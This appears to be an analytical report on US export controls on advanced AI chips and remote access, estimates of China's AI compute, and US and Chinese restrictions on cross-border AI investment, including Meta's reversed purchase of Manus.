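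BIS issued a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is the biggest expansion of these controls under Trump, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order required agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", but the rule covers ordinary AI chips and models.

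The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

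DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or roughly two months. With 750 chips, the same work would take about five months. The threshold therefore still allows a company to train a good model on rented chips, but the delay is almost as long as the gap between the two countries' best models. 750 chips would also be far too few for the much larger training runs of today's leading developers.

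A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips in each of several data centers. The rule counts the sites' chips together if the sites share workloads over a network, which they would have to do to train one model. Separate sites could still run copies of a finished model for different users, so this gap in the rule is more useful for serving customers than for training.

The rule puts most of the work of checking on the companies that sell and house the chips:

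1. Before shipping, the seller has to find out who the data center's customers are and whether Chinese companies own or control them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use.
3. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold later, its operator needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips.
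4. Data centers that already did this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

Foreign manufacturers can't avoid these duties by building the chips into their own servers. Under other export rules, a foreign product with only a small share of American parts is often exempt. That exemption doesn't apply here if the company knows about the forbidden use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

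An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. A data center could rent any number of chips to ByteDance to choose which videos TikTok users see, as long as it reported the arrangement. ByteDance couldn't use the same chips for its chatbot, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The second part of the rule now requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with forbidden users. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a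 license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the official summary of the rule does not mention.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on what they ship, how much and to whom. Microsoft could therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips without a license, while a Malaysian company would have to apply for one. But the exemption doesn't cover renting chips to China, so Microsoft would need a license, like anyone else, to give Alibaba access to 1,000 H100s in that data center.

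The American exemption may make smuggling harder, because BIS can supervise a few large American companies more easily than hundreds of foreign ones. It also gives the American companies an advantage over local competitors, so governments in the five countries have a commercial reason to resent it as well as a diplomatic one.

### Did the old rules already forbid this?

The government's legal position on renting out computing power is less secure than its position on exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that such rentals were not exports, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over these services, but Congress hasn't passed it.

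BIS now says that part of the practice has been illegal since 2023. A rule from that year requires a license for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets this to include chips that a Chinese company paid for and chips in a data center where it used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

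A court might treat the two parts of the policy differently. BIS has long set conditions on how buyers may use American exports, and a condition on new chips looks much the same. Punishing a Malaysian company for renting out chips in 2024 will be harder to justify, because BIS's published advice at the time suggested that such rentals were allowed.

### AI models

BIS has also tried to control models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export the parameters of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models, which the public can download, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). That much computation would take 50,000 H100s about two months at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. BIS would normally have refused licenses, except for exports to a group of close allies.

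BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The new rule covers certain AI models indirectly, by regulating the chips they run on. Holland & Knight report that the license requirement can apply even if a data center's customer is not Chinese, when that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. For example, a data center in Thailand might need a license to keep serving a Singaporean startup that trains a model for Alibaba.

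### What the government wants the limits to do

The stated aims have grown since 2022. The first rule targeted China's armed forces and surveillance. The 2026 rule is meant to "undermine" the ability of Chinese companies to train any advanced models on American chips. BIS justifies this by citing the harm such models could do through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation.

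A good argument for the wider aim is that a rule covering only military buyers would be easy to evade. The same chips can train a chatbot or a model that plans cyberattacks, and nobody outside the data center can easily tell which. Civilian models can also end up in military use, as Claude did in the Iran operation.

But the wider aim is also more likely to contribute to a security dilemma. The recommender exception is one of the few parts of the new rule that separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. A day after BIS released the rule, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026).

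### The dispute inside the administration

Commerce normally writes export controls, but it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

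The disagreement had become public three days before the rule came out, over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips.

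BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, which is looking into whether the company broke export control laws, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* (2026). Megaspeed is accused of illegally shipping chips into China, but has said that there is "no evidence" of this and that it takes American export law seriously. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

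Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". The H200 is level with the H100 under the TPP formula, so by that measure the sales Trump approved would be consistent with this limit. But the H200 is well above the H100 in memory, and the November rule doesn't settle which measure counts. The rule also leaves the review of license applications to BIS, part of the department that reportedly resisted tighter limits.

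## Have the chip limits slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American developers, yet their best models are only about half a year behind. Supporters of the chip limits cite the shortage, while critics point to how small the gap between the models is. Settling the dispute would require knowing how good Chinese AI would be today without the limits.

The gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't by itself show whether the chip limits slowed China, because their effect depends on how large the gap would have been without them. Suppose the gap is seven months. If it would have been two months without the limits, they set China back five months. If Chinese developers would have been seven months behind anyway because they had less money, the limits had no effect on the gap. If the chip shortage pushed them to find better methods, the gap might have been nine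 months without the limits, which would mean that the limits helped China.

There is also almost no earlier period to compare with, because the first broad controls came less than two months before ChatGPT. Besides the controls, distillation has probably narrowed the gap since then, and heavy American spending has probably widened it. Chips that Chinese companies bought before each new rule kept working afterward, so a rule can take years to have its full effect.

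### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent. The figures are in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Median estimate | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data, mostly from Nvidia |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | Simulation based on criminal cases and press reports |
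| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centers, with an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

The total is about 14 percent of ChinaTalk's worldwide figure of 20 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

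A Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals the compute of about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

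The difference is also large between individual data centers, which matters because developers usually train a model on chips that are close together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

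Chinese developers themselves have complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company, but money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Executives may blame chips to excuse weak results, but these complaints fit the estimates.

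### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest supplier of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

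Epoch reached the figure of 1.5 million by estimating how much memory Huawei could get:

- **750,000 chips** use slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT.
- **430,000 chips** use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- **240,000 chips** use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- **80,000 chips** use other smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

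About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports Epoch's total but not its breakdown.

Processors seem to be less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of processors a month. But Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 384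 in one system compared with Nvidia's 72.

The best evidence that the limits work is that particular shortages can be traced to particular rules. Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and Huawei now makes half its AI chips without it. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Epoch's estimates for 2026 contradict that claim.

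Some supporters of the limits exaggerate in the other direction. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch's figures, a 13-fold increase would bring it to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei has also beaten expectations before. An earlier Epoch AI article said it was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but Epoch now estimates that it made 800,000, many with foreign parts.

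### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has made the limits less effective, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations into a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were bound for China. Epoch adjusted this figure for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, and got 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells, which gives 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

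Much of the uncertainty comes from Epoch's assumption that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, which it chose partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. But Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate and Epoch AI's both draw on a study by the Center for a New American Security, so they are not independent. The center estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

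Renting probably gives Chinese developers more compute than smuggling does. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented chips would supply about 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's table implies a rented share of 36 percent. Both estimates are rough because cloud companies don't publish these figures. ChinaTalk asked four large American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

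Rented chips matter most for training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data center, so the distance to China matters little, despite ChinaTalk's doubt that developers could use distant chips for large training runs given the communication delays.

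In a social media post in November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell to China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If he is right, those companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

Tom's Hardware notes that developers who rent computing capacity share it with other customers and depend on the data center operator's schedule. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips if a large cluster breaks down. The limits can therefore make training slower and more expensive even when Chinese developers get around them.

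### China's turn to domestic chips

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, projects that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would have nearly 80 percent. In December, TrendForce (2025) had expected Chinese chips to take only about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

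Foreign companies wouldn't necessarily sell less. In the same December forecast, TrendForce expected China's high-end chip market to grow by over 60 percent in 2026. If the server market grew by 60 percent, foreign sales would stay about the same, while sales by Chinese suppliers would nearly double.

Other sources give Chinese chips a smaller share. The research firm IDC put it at nearly 41 percent of the AI server market in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half* (2026), while TrendForce's figures imply 66 percent. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that Fortune (2026) reported in July, Chinese executives said domestic products made up 30 percent of their spending on AI chips and would make up 46 percent over the next 12 months. All three show a share that is rising or already large. None of them shows how self-sufficient China is, because they measure different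 things and a Huawei chip with Samsung memory counts as domestic.

Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of their home market while supplying a small share of the world's compute. DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136 percent from a year earlier, but puts their share of the world market at only about 13 percent.

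The American limits are only part of the reason for this shift. Beijing has allowed only a few companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips and capped how many they can buy. The slow approval led Nvidia to take a $400 million charge for unsold stock. China's five-year plans had also made technological self-reliance a priority before the chip limits began.

The Institute for Progress argues that selling China more American chips would barely slow its chip industry, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers. Critics can reply that the limits also gave private companies a reason to switch to Chinese chips. Since 2022, any Chinese company that relies on Nvidia has had to worry that Washington might cut off its supply. Each company that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next one to do the same.

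### Did the shortage make Chinese developers more inventive?

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips, and it is usually cited as an example of innovation under constraint. The chips were H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, so V3 is better evidence of what good engineers can do with a small number of strong chips than of what they can do with weak ones.

Efficient methods also help both sides. If a new method cuts the compute needed for training by 90 percent and DeepSeek publishes it, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too. Such methods reduce China's disadvantage only if Chinese developers keep them secret, or if extra compute stops improving models.

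In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider response by counting how often developers copied public software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to large language models with other software, and Chinese developers with American ones.

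After these events, Chinese developers made on average about one extra copy per week for every seven language-model projects, compared with one for every 83 among American developers. The difference was greatest around the rules that directly restricted advanced compute. Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 China published more papers, relative to the United States, on topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

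The study has some serious weaknesses. Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's country from the time of day, and assigned all activity before 18:00 to China. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so their "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release may have led many people to copy AI projects even without the rule. The comparison of papers uses the number of papers on each topic instead of the topic's share of all AI papers, so it could reflect the rapid growth of Chinese AI research overall.

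Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they don't estimate how the limits changed the quality of Chinese models. Their evidence fits the more modest conclusion that Chinese developers put more effort into open and efficient models as chips became harder to get. That shift could still reduce American influence. American researchers, including some at large companies, now use Chinese open-weight models, although American patents hardly mention them.

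### Training models and serving users

The limits have probably delayed China's training of frontier models by months rather than years. China is now six or seven months behind the United States, and the limits can't have set it back by more than that unless it would otherwise have taken the lead. Renting Nvidia chips has probably reduced the effect a good deal. A chip shortage limits the experiments developers use to find out which methods work, as well as the final training run. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute, so they can try many more ideas.

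Huawei's chips don't yet offer a clear way around the chip limits. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages. The most expensive is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of small pieces of text, and Huawei didn't say which stage used its chips.

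The American rule of November 2026 will provide a better test, because Chinese developers could lose access to rented chips after the grace period for existing rentals ends in February 2027. If those chips have kept them close to the frontier, losing access should leave their models further behind. Tighter safeguards against distillation could also widen the gap, though.

The effect on serving users is probably larger, since the compute needed grows with the number of users. A company can train one excellent model on a few thousand chips and still not have enough to offer it to everyone who wants it. Chips that serve customers also can't be used for experiments, so research suffers too, as Lin's complaint shows. In the Bloomberg Intelligence survey, 80 percent of executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget in 2026, mostly because of expensive AI projects. High chip prices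 outside China may be part of the reason.

Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. To run a model, a chip first processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer, which depends more on fast memory. Huawei makes one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for processing questions and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for a version that generates answers. If the second version costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it delivers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Chinese companies had also legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which are good at running models, by April 2025. As Huawei's output grows, the chip shortage should therefore ease sooner for running models than for training them.

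### Why the answer could change over ten years

A chip limit may do little in its first year because companies still have their old chips and stockpiles. After that the effect grows. If the amount of compute sold worldwide doubles every nine months, it grows 16-fold in three years, and the share of new compute going to a country with a constant supply falls by 94 percent. China's supply is growing, but it would have to grow as fast as the world total to keep its share.

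Over ten years, the effect could reverse. As an invented example, suppose the limits cut China's yearly supply of new compute in half but raise its growth from 60 to 80 percent a year, because Chinese chipmakers have more customers and money. The yearly supply would be smaller than without the limits for almost six years, then larger, and by the tenth year it would be about 60 percent larger. If the limits raised growth only to 65 percent, catching up would take more than 22 years. Nobody has measured the real effect on growth.

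Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese chipmakers customers, but restrictions on lithography machines and memory stop those chipmakers from serving them. The case for selling China more chips while keeping the tool restrictions is that the sales would take customers away from Huawei without helping it make better chips. But they could give Chinese developers an enormous amount of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200s would exceed what China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the total in ChinaTalk's table.

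Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans to partly make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030. If the most important advances in AI come before that, the chip limits will have held China back when it mattered most. If they come in the late 2030s, China may have a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict.

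## What do the investment restrictions add?

American investors could help China build its own chip industry, or pay for Chinese developers to train models on the chips they already have. The US government therefore restricts investment as well as chips. Its outbound investment rules ban some American investments in Chinese technology companies and require investors to report others.

### Why restrict money?

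The investment restrictions aim to deny Chinese companies the expertise and contacts that good American investors bring, as well as their money. China has plenty of capital, so cutting off the money alone might achieve little. A venture capital firm, which buys shares in young companies, may take a seat on the board, help hire managers and introduce the founders to customers. Its reputation also reassures other investors. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) gives these "intangible benefits" as a main reason for the rules.

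Manus, for example, is a startup with Chinese founders whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). That is less than 0.1 percent of what China's major technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. But about seven months later, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Benchmark's support may have helped Manus find a buyer, though Meta also wanted the product to help it catch up with OpenAI and Google.

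### The rule in force since 2025

President Biden ordered the restrictions in Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023. The order covers investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

Investors have to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into the Chinese company and decide for themselves whether the rule allows the deal, whereas a chip exporter would apply for a license. If they have to report the deal, they can do so up to 30 days after it closes, and the U.S. Treasury Department may do no more than acknowledge the report. The rule covers joint ventures and some loans as well as purchases of shares. American companies also have to take reasonable steps to stop their foreign subsidiaries from making banned investments.

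For AI, the rule looks at what a system is for and how many arithmetic operations the company used to train it:

- **Banned:** investing in a company that trains a system with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it mainly uses biological sequence data. The ban also covers companies that develop AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use.
- **Reportable:** investing in a company that trains a system with more than 10²³ operations, or that intends its AI for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.
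- **Free:** investing in a company whose AI meets none of these tests.

DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. If each chip averaged 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed, training used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (2.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 400 trillion operations per second). That is about 40 times the reporting threshold but less than half the threshold for a ban.

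Suppose an American venture capital firm wants to pay $5 million for a stake in one of three private Chinese companies. None of them works for the armed forces, makes robots or appears on an American government blacklist. The last column shows what would happen under a rule that the Treasury proposed in October 2026:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposed rule |
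|---|---|---|
| A chatbot trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| A customer service model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Reportable | Banned |
| A crop forecasting model trained with 10²² operations | Free | Banned |

If one of these companies were listed on a stock exchange, the firm could normally buy its shares freely under either rule. This fits the purpose of the restrictions, because someone who buys a few shares on an exchange doesn't usually advise the company or introduce it to customers. But American money can still support a Chinese AI company once it has gone public.

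The 2025 rule also bans investment in Chinese companies that make chip design software or chipmaking machines, or that design chips powerful enough to fall under American export controls.

### The proposal for a wider ban

In December 2025 Congress put the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense act for fiscal 2026. The law extends the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026).

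The U.S. Treasury Department published its draft *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) on 22 October and is accepting comments until 7 December. The 2025 rule will stay in force until the new regulations take effect.

The draft would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, no matter how weak or harmless. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) concludes that this would probably include most companies based in China with an AI-enabled product, even if the product runs on someone else's model. A Chinese toymaker could therefore lose access to American venture capital for selling a talking bear built on Alibaba's Qwen, but not for using Qwen only to answer its own employees' questions.

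The Treasury wants to drop the thresholds because it says no single measure can now identify an advanced model. It points out that developers also improve models with synthetic data and new techniques after the main training run, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*. This is a good criticism of the thresholds, since distillation, for example, can give a model new skills for a small fraction of the compute the original model needed. But it doesn't explain why the government should apply the same rules to a talking toy bear as to a frontier model.

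The investment proposal is also broader than the chip rule of November 2026, which exempts recommendation systems. The proposal covers systems that make predictions or decisions, so an American fund probably couldn't buy a stake in a private Chinese company that developed recommendation systems.

Enforcing a broad ban would take staff. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). A fine of more than twice the investment should encourage other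 companies to report, but only if they think the Treasury is likely to catch them if they don't.

### Has American investment fallen?

The available figures show roughly how many deals are involved, but not whether American investment in Chinese AI has fallen since the rule took effect. The Treasury received roughly 100 reports in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The reports cover investments in chips as well as AI.

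For its new proposal, the Treasury looked at around 300 investments that nearly 230 American investors had made over three years, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms*. That is about 100 a year. After allowing for deals it might have missed, the Treasury estimated that about 200 a year could fall under the new rule. The proposal covers more technologies and countries, so the difference between 57 deals a year and 200 doesn't show that investment has risen.

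Deal counts are also a poor measure of how much money is involved. Benchmark's round for Manus was about 800 times as large as the investment that led to the July fine, but each would count as one deal. The counts exclude investments that Americans considered but dropped because of the rule, and those lost investments may be the rule's largest effect.

Even a sharp fall in investment after January 2025 wouldn't show that the rule caused it. Biden's order gave investors almost 17 months' warning, so some may have left early. Others may have stayed away because a shortage of chips made Chinese startups less promising, or because they feared Beijing would stop them selling their shares to a foreign buyer. The rule could also have reduced investment even if the total went up, since DeepSeek's success might otherwise have attracted more American money. No reliable estimate separates these causes.

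### Limits in the other direction

The United States also screens foreign investors who want to buy American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, looks for risks to national security. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that CFIUS treats a company as foreign if foreign nationals control it, even if it is incorporated in the United States. A Chinese investor therefore can't avoid a review by setting up a company in Delaware. The firm also reports closer scrutiny of deals involving chips and advanced manufacturing.

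The U.S. government wants to make these reviews easier for some investors. In February, the Treasury Department (2026) asked for public comments on how to streamline them, including through a "Known Investor Program".

China has its own reasons to control foreign investment. American supporters of the outbound rules complain that Beijing encourages or requires foreign companies to hand technology to Chinese competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Beijing can gain technology through foreign investment but lose it through a foreign takeover, a risk it faced when Meta bought Manus.

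### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The company behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Benchmark's investment, it laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. China Money Network writes that the move let the company get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Meta announced its purchase of the company in December 2025.

Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to cancel the sale. Beijing had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta said the deal was entirely legal.

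A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Trump and Xi. The person doubted that anyone could easily undo a finished deal. But *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out its product, while the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It also said it would delete data that some users had generated since Meta bought the company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

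Washington mainly wants to stop American investors from helping companies that stay in China. In 2024 it proposed exempting deals in which Americans buy out the Chinese owners, which can bring technology and talent under American control. Beijing is more worried about these buyouts.

Together, the two countries' rules leave Chinese founders with few ways to use American capital. American law may stop investors from funding founders who stay in China, and Beijing may stop those who move to Singapore from selling to an American company. The new American proposal would also make moving less useful, because it could cover a company based abroad but run mainly from China.

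A founder who expects these problems could leave China before building anything valuable, and China would lose the talent it wants to keep. Another might stay and rely on Chinese investors, in which case American investors would miss out on a share of the profits. The same restrictions can therefore leave both countries worse off, even if each government meets its immediate goal.

### Do the rules close a gap or cut useful ties?

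Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that investment can speed up the development of military technology as surely as transferring technology can. The best example is a Chinese company that designs a substitute for an Nvidia chip. Export controls make the substitute more valuable, and without investment rules an American fund could profit by paying for its development. The fund could also give a Chinese developer money to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, or advise it on which engineers to hire. Export controls on goods wouldn't stop any of this.

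According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents reply that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks. They can also argue that American money is easy to replace. DeepSeek's founder complained of a shortage of chips, not money, and investors from other countries could take the Americans' place. American rules don't stop a European fund from investing its own money, though the European Union began considering rules on outbound investment in 2025.

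A large developer can probably replace American investors' money more easily than a startup can. DeepSeek's founder also runs a hedge fund, so his experience isn't typical. A young company without rich backers may need an American investor's contacts more, but it is also less likely to be building a frontier model or an advanced chip.

Cutting these ties could also weaken American security. An American on the board of a Chinese startup can see who its customers are and how good its technology is. If American investors leave, the startup may turn to state funds and become more dependent on the government that Washington is worried about. The reporting requirement is a compromise under which some deals can go ahead but investors must report them to the Treasury. The new proposal would end it for AI investments, so the Treasury would learn less from American investors about smaller Chinese AI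 companies, including those whose products pose little danger.

The ban on funding Chinese chip companies is easier to defend than the proposed ban on funding almost any company that develops AI, because it directly supports the export controls and affects far fewer companies. But it probably adds only a little to those controls, since a lack of advanced machines and memory holds back Chinese chipmakers more than a lack of money does.

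Americans can also support Chinese developers by buying their products, which the investment rules don't forbid. In November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making American companies that use Chinese AI models disclose this on their websites. That could discourage some customers, but an American company could still pay Alibaba to use a model that an American fund couldn't invest in privately.

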